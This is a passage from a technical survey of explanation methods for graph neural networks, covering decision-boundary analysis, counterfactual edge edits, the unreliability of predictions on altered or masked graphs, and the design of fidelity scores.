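### The boundary between two classes

RCExplainer derives its surfaces from many graphs but explains one input at a time. GNNBoundary (Wang and Shen) instead describes the whole boundary between two classes, using newly generated graphs that the classifier scores as equally likely to belong to either class.

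Not every pair of classes shares a boundary, so GNNBoundary first looks for adjacent pairs. It samples one graph from each class and follows a straight line between their embeddings in the last hidden layer. If the classifier predicts no third class anywhere along the line, the pair of graphs counts as evidence that the classes are adjacent. Suppose the logit of class A falls from 3 to −1 along the line while that of class B rises from −1 to 3, so that they meet at 1. If class C has a constant logit of 0.5, the line passes directly from A's region to B's, but if that logit is 1.5, the line passes through C's region.

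The degree of adjacency between two classes is the share of sampled pairs, one graph from each class, for which the path between them crosses no third class. Wang and Shen sampled 10,000 pairs of graphs for every two classes and, with a threshold of 0.8, found 11 pairs of adjacent classes across three datasets. A classifier of physicists' collaboration networks had a boundary between high-energy physics and each of the other two fields, but not between condensed matter and astrophysics.

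To generate a boundary graph, GNNBoundary learns a probability for each possible edge and a distribution over node types. It samples nearly binary edge weights with the same formula as PGExplainer. The obvious loss would be cross-entropy with a target of 0.5 for both classes, but this sometimes lowers the logit of a class that the graph should resemble. Wang and Shen instead minimise

$$\beta\sum_{k \notin \{c_1,c_2\}} f_k\, p_k^2 \;-\; \alpha\sum_{k \in \{c_1,c_2\}} f_k\,(1-p_k)^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[p_k < \max_j p_j\big]$$

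where $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the probabilities $p_k$ count as constants in the gradient. If the two target classes have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, cross-entropy pushes the leading logit down and the other up. The new loss leaves the leading logit alone and raises the other, so the graph gains features of the weaker class without a direct push to lose those of the stronger one.

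The search stops when both probabilities are between 0.45 and 0.55 and the graph is small enough. Across 1,000 runs for each pair, GNNBoundary reached this band within 500 steps in 57% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair. Cross-entropy reached it in 25% to 100% of runs and never did better on the same pair. The 500 graphs that Wang and Shen kept for each pair had average probabilities between 0.47 and 0.53, but these averages are not an independent test because the method accepts only results inside the band. The stopping rule also uses the average of the learned distribution. This average can have fractional edges, so a real graph drawn from the distribution may lie further from the boundary.

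Wang and Shen derive three measures from the boundary graphs:

- The margin is the shortest distance between the embedding of any graph in the class and that of any boundary graph.
- The thickness is an average over many such pairs. It measures how much of the line between the two embeddings has probabilities that differ by less than 0.75.
- The complexity describes how the embeddings of the boundary graphs vary. It is 0 if they vary in only one direction and 1 if they vary equally in all directions.

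The four-edge node shows how margin and thickness differ from the distance for one input. Here the logit serves as a one-number embedding, with the boundary at 0. The full graph has a distance of 1.5, but the margin of the positive class is 0.5 because the graph with only *b* is that close. The probabilities differ by less than 0.75 when the logit is below 1.95, so each of the ten positive subsets contributes its logit or 1.95, whichever is smaller, and the thickness is 1.19. A user could not learn from either figure that deleting *a* changes this prediction. Both measure how close the class comes to the boundary in general, which matters more for judging whether a model is robust.

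Wang and Shen found that smaller margins went with more frequent mistakes in their examples. High-energy physics had a smaller margin towards astrophysics than towards condensed matter, and the classifier confused it with astrophysics more often. They compare only selected pairs and report no overall correlation, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

The complexity measure is less convincing as a description of the boundary's shape. It uses the last hidden layer, where the boundary between two classes is always flat. A higher value therefore means only that the generated graphs are spread over more directions, not that the boundary bends more. The values were close to 0 for a synthetic dataset that the model classified almost perfectly, and 0.08 to 0.23 for enzymes, where its test accuracy was 52%.

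### Adding edges and changing features

CF-GNNExplainer's mask, like GNNExplainer's, cannot add edges. The gradient for a missing edge is always 0, even when adding that edge would help. *Beyond Edge Deletion* presents XPlore, which avoids this problem by giving every possible edge a trainable number that starts near 1 for existing edges and near 0 for missing ones. XPlore can also change node features.

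One of XPlore's 18 datasets requires a GNN to tell trees from graphs with cycles. Deleting edges can break a cycle but can't create one. CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges, changed the class of 50.0% of the graphs, while a version of XPlore that could add and delete edges but not change features reached 99.7%. On MUTAG, the rates were 10.1% for CF-GNNExplainer, 45.7% for XPlore with edge changes only, and 67.6% when XPlore could also change features freely.

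These rates do not show that XPlore finds the nearest boundary. The algorithm as printed adds random noise to the starting values and includes an edge if its value is at least 0, so about half of all missing edges would be present from the start. For a graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, that is roughly 137 of the 275 missing edges. The code may differ from the printed algorithm, but the paper does report that XPlore generally makes many edits. The paper argues that similarity between graph embeddings can matter more than the number of edits.

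Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, keep the number of edits small. They use a loan applicant, Alice, to show why edges sometimes need to be added. Approval requires an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so deleting connections can't help her, but adding one changes the decision.

A large graph has too many missing edges to try them all, so ATEX-CF takes its candidates from an adversarial attack, a method designed to make a GNN fail with a few edits. Each candidate has a number between −1 and 1. Values above 0.5 add an edge, values below −0.5 delete one, and the method keeps only the strongest few. Its loss rewards changing the class and penalizes the number of edits and unusual changes in the local structure. At the end, the method undoes edits one by one, starting with the least important, and restores an edit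 only if the original class returns without it.

With a limit of five edits, ATEX-CF changed the predicted class of 72% of the tested papers in Cora, using 1.6 edits on average when it succeeded. CF-GNNExplainer changed 49%, using 1.7 edits on average. On ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network, ATEX-CF changed 90% and CF-GNNExplainer 45%. The clearest evidence that additions help comes from a test that increased how much of the edit budget each addition used. With a budget of 20, ATEX-CF changed 70% of predictions in Cora when an addition used as much of the budget as a deletion, but only 42% when an addition required 21 and was therefore impossible.

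### How close do the methods get?

Villia and colleagues compared several recent methods with their exhaustive search of up to four edits. Among them, CF² learns a deletion mask, while RSGG-CE, D4Explainer and GIST can also add edges. RSGG-CE and D4Explainer use generative models, and GIST borrows from image style transfer. GCFExplainer looks for changes that work for many graphs at once. The table shows how often each method changed the class and how many edits it needed on average when it did.

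| Method | BA-2Motifs, class changed | BA-2Motifs, edits | BBBP, class changed | BBBP, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of up to four edits | 100% | 1.0 | 65% | 1.6 |
| CF² | 79% | 5.1 | 22% | 2.1 |
| RSGG-CE | 96% | 8.5 | 34% | 4.7 |
| D4Explainer | 88% | 36.7 | 90% | 10.5 |
| GIST | 57% | 29.6 | 38% | 28.0 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 4.3 | 100% | 16.8 |

On BA-2Motifs, every graph was one edit from the boundary, yet the other methods made between 4 and 37 edits on average. Their explanations therefore make the boundary look much farther away than it is. On BBBP, the simple search succeeded less often, partly because it ran out of time, and its average covers only graphs with a nearby crossing. Even so, GIST's 28 edits are more than the average molecule's 25 bonds.

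Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. In the comparison by Villia and colleagues, CF-GNNExplainer changed the class of every tested node in Cora, but in the ATEX-CF experiments it changed only 49%. The GNNs and the limits on edits differed, so neither figure is a fixed property of the method. In *MPGE*, raising the limit from 8 to 32 deletions increased the success rate of the paper's own method from 9.7% to 23.6% on one dataset, but the rate stayed at 6.9% on AIDS. A failed search by this method doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists, because it tries deletions in only one order.

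### When a flip is not a reason

The smallest change that flips the class may still be a poor explanation. In BA-2Motifs, a graph's correct label depends only on whether it contains a house or a cycle. Only 60% of the edits from the simple search touched the house or cycle. The rest changed the GNN's answer by altering parts of the graph that don't affect the correct label. Villia and colleagues describe the 60% score as low, but it was the highest of the six methods on that dataset.

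Sun and colleagues give an example in which adding a link from "wine glass" to "motorcycle" and removing one from "handbag" to "person" makes "wine glass" the top prediction for a photograph of a person with a motorcycle. These edits cross the model's boundary, and a developer would want to know about them, but they are hard to accept as a reason why the model recognised the motorcycle.

The sources disagree about what to do with such edits. Bajaj and colleagues distinguish their work from adversarial attacks, which they say may not explain the original prediction. Zhang and colleagues use an attack to suggest edges and rely on penalties to remove implausible ones. Their main penalty divides the change in a node's number of connections by one plus the original number. If Alice has three connections, linking her to a friend who also has three adds 0.5 to the penalty, while linking her to a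 billionaire with 99 adds 0.26. The penalty therefore favours the link to the billionaire, which the paper gives as an example of an implausible change. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula to score plausibility in their experiments, so ATEX-CF's high scores partly reflect that it was trained to reduce this penalty.

Molecular graphs need stricter rules because deleting an edge can leave loose atoms or a chemically invalid structure, and the GNN still returns a class for it. *MPGE* therefore includes a separate search for BBBP that cuts only single bonds outside rings, keeps one connected piece, fills in the missing hydrogen atoms and rejects any result that fails a standard chemistry check. These constraints ensure that the result is a valid structure on paper, but not that anyone could make the molecule or that it would behave as the GNN predicts.

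How realistic the altered graph must be depends on the user's question. Someone testing a GNN for weaknesses can use any graph that flips the prediction, even an impossible molecule, because it shows where the boundary runs. A chemist who wants to make a compound less toxic needs a real compound that flips the prediction, and the nearest one may be much further from the original than the nearest point on the boundary. A flip on a graph unlike the training data is also weaker evidence about why the GNN classified the original as it did.

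## Can predictions on altered graphs be trusted as evidence?

Apart from GraphLIME, the main methods above rely on the GNN's predictions for altered graphs, in which edges are missing or weaker than normal or some features are random. A common objection is that these predictions may reveal little about how the GNN classified the original. The objection has three premises:

1. The GNN learned from whole graphs, with every edge fully present.
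2. The altered graphs are very different from those graphs.
3. Training shapes the GNN's output on graphs like the training graphs but leaves its output on other graphs largely open.

Deleting edges can change a GNN's output because the graph has lost the evidence for its class, or because the GNN never learned to classify such a graph. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats the difference between full graphs and subgraphs as a confounder because both that difference and the subgraph's content affect the prediction.

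### Two networks that agree on every training graph

To illustrate the third premise, suppose every training graph has 25 edges and the task is to detect a house, which has six edges. Let $h$ be 1 if the graph contains a house and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E$ be the number of edges. Network A computes the logit $4h - 2$, and network B computes $4h + 0.4E - 12$. With 25 edges, both give 2 for a graph with a house and −2 for one without.

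| Graph | Edges | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph with a house | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| House alone | 6 | 2 | −5.6 |
| Everything except the house | 19 | −2 | −4.4 |
| House kept, six other edges deleted | 19 | 2 | −0.4 |

The house is sufficient for the positive class in A but not in B, where deleting any six edges outside the house also changes the class. The training data can't distinguish the two networks, so a GNN could learn to behave like either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation".

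The extent to which the second premise holds varies by dataset. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) compared the GNN's embedding of each graph with that of the graph's known correct explanation alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.58 on BA-2motifs and 0.78 on MUTAG, but 0.96 on the tree dataset with cycles. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also found a clear shift on BA-2motifs, both for the correct explanations and for the graphs with those explanations removed.

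A shifted embedding does no harm if it stays on the right side of the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk is greatest when the classes lie close together, because even a small shift can cross the boundary. In an example from *GInX-Eval* (2023), the GNN classified the explanatory subgraphs of a toxic molecule as non-toxic.

### What fractional weights add

Graphs with soft masks also differ from the training data in their edge weights. In their work on robust surrogates, Chen and colleagues trained a GCN on ordinary BA-2motifs graphs, then varied the weights of the motif's edges and of all the other edges. Accuracy was high only when both weights were near 1. The GCN classified one graph correctly at full weight but misclassified it when the motif's edges had a weight of 0.9 and the rest 0.3. A mask with those values would be close to a perfect explanation, yet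 GNNExplainer's loss would penalise it because the GCN predicts the wrong class.

Yuan and colleagues call a related difficulty the "introduced evidence" problem: the mask's values can themselves add information to the graph. For example, suppose a target has two neighbours whose messages are each worth 1, and the GNN computes from their sum $s$

$$z = -1 + 4\big[\max(0, s-1) - 2\max(0, s-1.5)\big]$$

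With zero, one or two real edges, $s$ is 0, 1 or 2 and the logit is always −1. With a weight of 0.75 on each edge, $s$ is 1.5 and the logit is 1. A user who trained a mask for the positive class could therefore find apparent evidence for it, even though no subset of the two edges produces a positive prediction.

Fractional weights can also fail to remove information. Some networks rescale each representation to a fixed length. If the only message a node receives is (3, 4), rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). With a mask value of 0.01, the message becomes (0.03, 0.04), and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) again. The size penalty would count this edge as almost absent, even though the GNN gets the same rescaled representation as it would without the mask.

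According to Yuan and colleagues, GNNExplainer cannot avoid introduced evidence, while PGExplainer and GraphMask largely alleviate it by sampling nearly binary masks. This overstates PGExplainer's success, because its recommended temperatures rarely produce weights near 0 or 1. Zorro's hard masks avoid the problem, but a hard mask can still produce an input unlike the training data.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, identify another effect of masks, which is that they make messages smaller. Let $\eta_e$ be edge $e$'s share of the total squared length of all messages in a layer. In the first layer, masking multiplies that total by

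$$1 - \sum_e (1 - m_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

where $m_e$ is the edge's mask value. If every edge has a weight of 0.5, the total falls to 25%. In a linear network that passes on only the neighbours' messages, it falls to about 6% in the second layer and 1.6% in the third. The shrinkage doesn't always compound like this. If two messages of 1 and −1 cancel, for instance, silencing one of them makes the next layer's message larger.

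To check whether poor masks caused the problem, Luo and colleagues used the known correct explanations as masks. The embeddings still shifted away from those of the original graphs, and the gap in message size grew with each layer, so a more accurate explainer would not solve the problem by itself.

### Two ways to remove an edge

Even when the mask contains only zeros and ones, "removing an edge" can mean two things. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph, from message suppression, which keeps the edge but sets its message to zero. After structural deletion, the GNN recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as each node's number of neighbours and the attention it gives each one. Message suppression leaves these quantities unchanged.

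If a layer divides each message by the number of neighbours, each message to a node with three neighbours has a coefficient of 1/3. Structural deletion of two of the edges raises the remaining message's coefficient to 1, while message suppression on the same edges leaves it at 1/3.

How edges are removed can decide whether the predicted class changes. Suppose the three messages have values 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the logit is their average minus 0.5. The full graph has a logit of 0.3. Removing the first two edges gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 under structural deletion, which averages over the one remaining message, and 0.9/3 − 0.5 = −0.2 under message suppression, which still divides by three. The two edges are therefore a counterfactual explanation only under message suppression.

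Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal always agree if every layer meets two conditions and the final output depends only on the nodes' final representations:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the combined message. A sum meets this condition, but an average doesn't, because the zero still counts in the denominator.
- Removing one edge never changes the coefficients of the others. Fixed coefficients meet this condition, but the GCN's depend on how many neighbours each node has, and attention coefficients depend on which other edges compete for attention.

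The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums its messages with equal coefficients, meets both conditions, as does the four-edge node used throughout. The GCN and GATv2, a version of the graph attention network, fail the second. To see how much this can matter, Di Mauro and colleagues tried every set of removals on a small graph with untrained networks. The largest difference in the logit was 0 for GIN, 0.61 for the GCN and 0.72 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE with the same weights, it was 0 when the network summed messages and 0.41 when it averaged them.

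The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if a layer multiplied each message by the number of neighbours and then took the average, the two effects would cancel. When a layer uses a sum, the removed messages contribute nothing either way, so the whole difference in its first output comes from the remaining messages.

A fractional mask can also have either meaning. PyTorch Geometric applies GNNExplainer's mask after normalisation, which corresponds to message suppression. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) extends CF-GNNExplainer's approach to graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes, and recomputes the number of connections whenever the mask changes the structure. The choice affects the shrinkage that Luo and colleagues describe. In a layer that averages its messages, a weight of 0.5 on every edge halves the result if the mask acts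 after normalisation, but leaves it unchanged if the mask acts before, because the weights then also appear in the denominator.

### A ranking usually does best under its own kind of removal

Anyone who designs an explainer has to choose how to remove edges, and so does anyone who tests an explanation by removing its edges. Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much these two choices interact. They used nine datasets and trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers.

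They ranked edges with integrated gradients, which gives each edge a gate between 0 and 1 and adds up the gradient of the logit as the gates open. For one ranking the gate acted before normalisation or attention, as in structural deletion. For the other it acted on the finished message, as in message suppression. They then removed the top 10% to 50% of each ranking in both ways and measured the average fall in the logit of the original class. This gives four scores, where $F_{SM}$, for instance, is the score of the structural ranking under message suppression. Two differences summarise them:

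$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}$$

$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead under structural deletion, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead under message suppression. If their sum is not 0, the comparison between the rankings depends on the kind of removal. If both are positive, each ranking does better under its own kind of removal.

The nine GIN cases served as a control because the two kinds of removal should agree exactly there. The largest difference in the logit score was below 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error, so a fault in the code is unlikely to have caused the differences in the other cases.

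Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the Tox21 dataset, where the networks had learned very little, which left 11 GCN and GATv2 cases. The sum was clearly positive in ten, and each ranking did best under its own kind of removal in nine. The table shows two typical cases and the two exceptions.

| Dataset and network | Structural ranking's lead under deletion | Message ranking's lead under suppression | Sum |
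|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

On Synth-Dist, where the class depends on the distance between two houses, the message ranking did better under both kinds of removal. On BA-2Motifs, the sum was not clearly different from 0, and it changed from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

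A ranking predictably does well under the kind of edge removal used to build it, so a comparison between two explainers can depend on how the tester removed the edges. Di Mauro and colleagues stress that a larger fall in the logit doesn't make one ranking the better explanation.

The result also depends on other details of the test. The count fell from nine cases to eight when the test measured the drop in the original class's lead over the other classes instead of the drop in its logit. GNNs usually treat an undirected edge as two directed ones, and the main experiment could remove one direction and leave the other. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, each ranking won under its own kind of removal in all 11 cases.

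The results for GNNExplainer were weaker. Di Mauro and colleagues trained both kinds of mask for 100 steps from five random starts per graph, and each mask did better than the other under its own kind of removal in only four of the 11 cases. On BA-MultiShapes, each mask did better under the other mask's kind of removal. Even so, when they kept PyTorch Geometric's ranking fixed and changed only how they removed the edges, the logit score differed clearly in seven cases, favouring suppression in five and deletion in two.

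However, different starts on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings, and a separate pilot did not establish that the rankings had converged at any length up to 1,600 steps. The four-of-11 result could therefore mean that the kind of removal matters less for learned masks, or that these masks were too noisy to show its effect. The disagreement between starts also makes a single GNNExplainer run poor evidence about which edges a GNN uses, whatever the kind of removal.

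Di Mauro and colleagues don't recommend structural deletion over message suppression, or the reverse. Structural deletion is appropriate for testing what the GNN would predict if a relation didn't exist, but it can produce impossible molecules. Message suppression suits questions about what the GNN does with the information an edge carries, though it can lead to internal computations that never occurred in training.

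### Putting the explanation into another graph

Several methods try to repair the explainer so that the GNN runs on more familiar inputs. Similar repairs exist for fidelity scores. MixupExplainer, the method of Zhang and colleagues, attaches the explanation to the background of another graph. To explain graph $a$, it takes five steps:

1. Pick another graph $b$ from the dataset at random, whatever its class.
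2. Compute masks $M_a$ and $M_b$ for both graphs with an existing explainer, such as GNNExplainer or PGExplainer.
3. Keep the explanation of $a$ and everything in $b$ except its explanation.
4. Join the two parts with a few random edges and run the GNN on the result.
5. Adjust the explainer so that the mixed graph gets the original class of $a$.

If both graphs have the same nodes, and $A_b$ is the adjacency matrix of $b$, the edge weights of the mixed graph are

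$$M_{\text{mix}} = \lambda M_a + (A_b - \lambda M_b)$$

with $\lambda = 1$ as the default. For a graph with a house, the GNN then classifies the house together with an ordinary background instead of the house alone. In the example of networks A and B, this would bring the number of edges back to about 25, so both networks would recognise the house.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the mixed graphs are at least as close to the original distribution as the explanations alone. The proof assumes that the masks are already correct and that a graph's explanation and background are independent. Early in training the masks are not correct, so the "background" of $b$ may still contain the evidence for its class. In molecules, the background may also depend on the chemical group that determines the class.

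The mixed graph is also less ordinary than it looks from the formula. When the two graphs have different nodes, the method keeps all the nodes of both, so two 25-node graphs become one with 50 nodes. The edge weights are still fractional.

The next table shows how similar the embeddings were to those of the original graphs and how well each explainer separated the correct edges from the others (AUC). A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

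| Dataset | Similarity, explanation alone | Similarity, mixed graph | GNNExplainer, before and after | PGExplainer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.88, 0.89 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| BA-Community | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.68, 0.79 | 0.83, 0.96 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.77 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38, 0.50 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.66, 0.87 | 0.68, 0.92 |
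| MUTAG | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.54, 0.61 | 0.84, 0.87 |

Zhang and colleagues report that gains in AUC correlate strongly with gains in similarity. The gains were large on BA-2motifs and almost absent on Tree-Circles, where the explanations were already close to the original graphs. BA-Shapes fits this pattern less well, since similarity rose sharply there but GNNExplainer barely improved. The 32% gain on Tree-Grid only brought GNNExplainer from worse than chance up to chance.

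A test of the setting $\lambda$ is harder to reconcile with the theory. On BA-2motifs, PGExplainer did best with $\lambda = 0.1$. At that value, the explanation of $a$ has at most a tenth of its normal weight, while the explanation of $b$ keeps at least nine tenths, so the mixed graph contains far more evidence for the class of $b$ than for the class of $a$. Mixing may still help at this setting, but not by placing the explanation of $a$ in a neutral background.

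Later results are also mixed. In GCN tests by Chen and colleagues, MixupExplainer scored higher than PGExplainer on BA-2motifs (0.85 vs. 0.67) and MUTAG (0.80 vs. 0.53), but lower on two other molecular datasets, including Alkane-Carbonyl (0.44 vs. 0.78).

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Soft Masks* that fractional masks let irrelevant parts of a graph leak into the mixture. Their method, the Hard-Perturbation Mixup Explainer (HPME), uses graph pooling to group nodes and extract a subgraph with a definite boundary, then mixes graphs by replacing whole structures. This addresses both the leak and the unfamiliar fractional weights. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists an AUC of 0.971 on BA-2motifs for HPME and 0.878 for the method of Zhang and colleagues. On graphs with both a house and a grid, the listed scores are 0.979 and 0.804. These scores measure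 how well the methods find planted motifs. Replacing whole structures could still combine parts of two molecules into one that can't exist.

### Changing the network or the perturbation

STORE, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and trains a surrogate GNN that can handle weighted graphs. It runs an explainer on the original GNN, selects the top 90% of each graph's edges, and gives them random weights from a high range and the rest random weights from a low range. The two ranges centre on about 0.75 and 0.25 with the gap that worked best on BA-2motifs. STORE trains the surrogate on both the original and the weighted graphs, then trains a new explainer on the surrogate. Two further rounds select the top 70% and then the top 50% of the edges.

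With a GCN, STORE raised PGExplainer's AUC from 0.53 to 0.77 on MUTAG and from 0.67 to 0.76 on BA-2motifs. The results varied widely across the ten seeds, with a new GNN trained for each. If the runs are independent, the gain on BA-2motifs is smaller than its standard error of about 0.13. GNNExplainer's scores mostly changed little, and fell slightly on one dataset.

The main difficulty is that STORE explains a surrogate network instead of the original GCN. The surrogate predicted the same class as the original GCN for 93.5% of test graphs in BA-2motifs, but for only 80.3% in MUTAG. For about one MUTAG molecule in five, an explanation of the surrogate therefore concerns a prediction that the original GCN didn't make. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks have the same explanation if that explanation is unique and both networks are close to the best possible accuracy. The guarantee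 becomes tighter as the best possible error approaches zero. The original GCN's test accuracy on MUTAG was 77%, so the proof offers little assurance there.

Retraining can also hide a fault in the original network that the explanation should reveal. On MUTAG, the original GCN stayed accurate when the known explanatory edges had low weights and the other edges had high weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GCN may rely on spurious background structure. The retrained surrogate depended more on the explanatory edges than the original did, which may account for part of the higher AUC.

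NICE leaves the network as it is and changes how the explainer perturbs it. Instead of shrinking a message $m$ towards zero, Luo and colleagues mix it with a random message $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and entirely replaced by noise at $\rho = 0$. The random direction is as likely to point towards $m$ as away from it, so the average squared length is the same at every $\rho$. NICE searches for the least restoration that reliably recovers the original prediction, then scores each edge by its contribution along the path from noise to that point. On eight benchmarks, its AUC averaged 7.57% higher than that of the best competing method.

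This keeps each message at its usual size, but it can change the size of their sum. Four identical messages of length 1 add up to length 4, while four in random directions typically add up to about 2. Random messages can also be unfamiliar to the GNN in other ways. For example, they almost always contain negative numbers, which the GNN's usual messages never do if they come straight from a layer that sets negative values to zero.

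Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space*, introduce IDEA, a method that learns a set of typical explanatory patterns from the GNN's representations. It trains the explainer to make the explanation resemble the same patterns as the original graph, after filtering out the part of the original's representation that doesn't help predict the class. They report an average gain of 4.45% in AUC. But IDEA still has to run the GNN's encoder on the isolated explanation, and the filtering comes after this step, where the unfamiliar graph can cause errors.

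### Being true to the model or to the data

One reply to the objection is that a GNN's behaviour on unusual graphs is still part of its behaviour, so a faithful account of the GNN may need to include it. Researchers had the same dispute over Shapley values for tabular data, which *ExplainerPFN* (2026) summarises as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. An "interventional" Shapley value replaces missing features without regard to the remaining ones, which can create combinations that never occur. A "conditional" one uses only values that plausibly go with the remaining features, but it has to estimate those values and can get them wrong.

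*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the interventional kind when the goal is to explain the model, because it gives credit only to features the model uses. For a model of loan defaults, the paper ranked the features both ways and replaced the highest-ranked ones with their averages. The predicted risk fell far more under the interventional ranking. But the test favours that ranking, because both replace features without regard to the others. In the experiments of Di Mauro and colleagues, a ranking similarly did best under its own kind of removal.

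The argument against trusting these predictions is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can dominate the explanation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes classifiers that were at least 99.5% accurate and indistinguishable on realistic data but behaved differently where there was no data. Their interventional Shapley values differed substantially.

The same choice applies to networks A and B. Someone who will use them only on graphs with 25 edges has no reason to prefer one to the other, and an explanation that mentions B's use of the edge count would be a distraction. But anyone who plans to use B on smaller graphs needs to know that it relies on the edge count, because it will miss the houses in them. Wang and Shen define the boundary over all graphs, so B's change of class after six deletions is a real crossing, but it does not explain why B distinguished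 one training graph from another.

A control can sometimes separate the two. Deleting the six edges of the house lowers B's logit by 6.4, and deleting six other edges lowers it by 2.4. The difference of 4 equals the drop in A's logit when the house is deleted. Comparing deletions of the same size removes the effect of edge count on B's logit, but it would not correct for a shift that depends on which edges are missing, such as when a deletion splits a molecule in two.

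## How accurate and how stable are these explanations?

Researchers judge the accuracy of an explanation in two main ways. They compare it with a pattern that they planted in the data, or they alter the graph and measure the explanation's fidelity to the model. Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the GNN gives its original class on graph $G$, and let $R$ be the explanation. The usual fidelity scores are

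$$\text{Fid}^+ = p(G) - p(G \setminus R), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = p(G) - p(R)$$

Fid⁺ is high when the prediction depends on the explanation. Fid⁻ is near 0 when the explanation alone is enough for the prediction.

The two tests can disagree. If the dataset's designer planted edges *a* and *b* as the pattern for the four-edge node with logit $z = -0.5 + 2a + b - c + 0d$, an explanation containing only *a* gets the same mark as one containing only *b*, because each recovers half of the pattern. But *a* has a Fid⁺ of 0.44 and a Fid⁻ of 0, while *b* scores 0.20 on both, so *a* clearly explains the model better.

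### When the planted pattern is not the model's reason

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer, 2021) argues that although a planted pattern determines the label in the data, a GNN may reach the same label in another way. The GNN may rely on other evidence that tends to accompany the pattern, it may need only part of the pattern, or it may have learned the task badly. An explainer that correctly reports what such a GNN uses then gets a lower score. The test can also be too easy if the pattern fills most of the computation graph, because random choices then score well, as they did on TREE-GRID.

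A GNN can predict the correct class from only part of a planted motif. The house motif, for example, has six edges, which form a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explainer that returned only the triangle would miss half of the planted edges, even though the triangle was enough for the prediction. The paper recommends searching for the smallest motif that leaves the GNN confident and using it as the correct explanation for that GNN.

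Faber and his co-authors instead built tasks that a GNN can't solve without the intended evidence. In the infection task, which He and colleagues also used, the GNN can compute a node's distance from the infection only from messages passed along the connecting edges.

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, used a graph generator designed to avoid redundant and trivial explanations. They also asked whether misclassified nodes make a test unfair. A GNN that gets a node wrong may not have used the planted pattern that explanations are scored against, so explanations of wrong predictions should match it less well. The researchers found no notable difference between explanations of correct and wrong predictions. Wrong predictions may do little harm to these tests. Or the explainer may pick out the pattern by its shape, whether or not the GNN used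 it, in which case a high score would be poor evidence of what the GNN used.

There is also evidence that the two kinds of test often agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* combined a necessity score with a sufficiency score and found that the result correlated strongly with planted-pattern scores on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. This supports using fidelity to compare methods when nobody knows the correct pattern, at least on data where the GNN is likely to use that pattern, but it can't establish that a particular explanation is right.

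A correct minimal pattern can have the worst possible fidelity. Suppose a graph contains two houses and either one is enough for the class. Deleting the first house doesn't change the prediction, because the second remains. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is 0 if either is 0, and proves that minimal explanations score exactly 0 on some tasks. A minimal explanation shows one way to get the class, while a faithful explanation in this sense has to include every cause of the prediction.

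### Repairing the fidelity scores

Fidelity scores rely on altered graphs, so they have the problem described in the previous section with networks A and B. B also relies on the number of edges and misclassifies the house when the rest of the graph is removed, so the house looks insufficient under Fid⁻.

Robust Fidelity, introduced in 2023, deletes a random selection of edges from the explanation or from the rest of the graph, instead of deleting either part completely. If each of the 19 edges outside the house is deleted with a probability of 0.1, about two are missing on average, and B keeps its class in at least 96% of draws. If edges of the house are deleted with the same probability instead, at least one is missing in 47% of draws, and both networks change class whenever this happens. The score now picks out the house for both networks, but it measures only what happens near the original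 graph, so it would miss evidence that matters only after many edges have been deleted.

*GInX-Eval* adapts the model instead of limiting the deletions. It removes the edges that an explainer ranks highest, fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced graphs and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the model has now been trained on reduced graphs, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed edges carried information. For reference, it scores random edge weights, the known correct explanation and an inverted version of that explanation, in which every weight $w$ becomes $1-w$. A sound test should rank the correct explanation above the inverted one.

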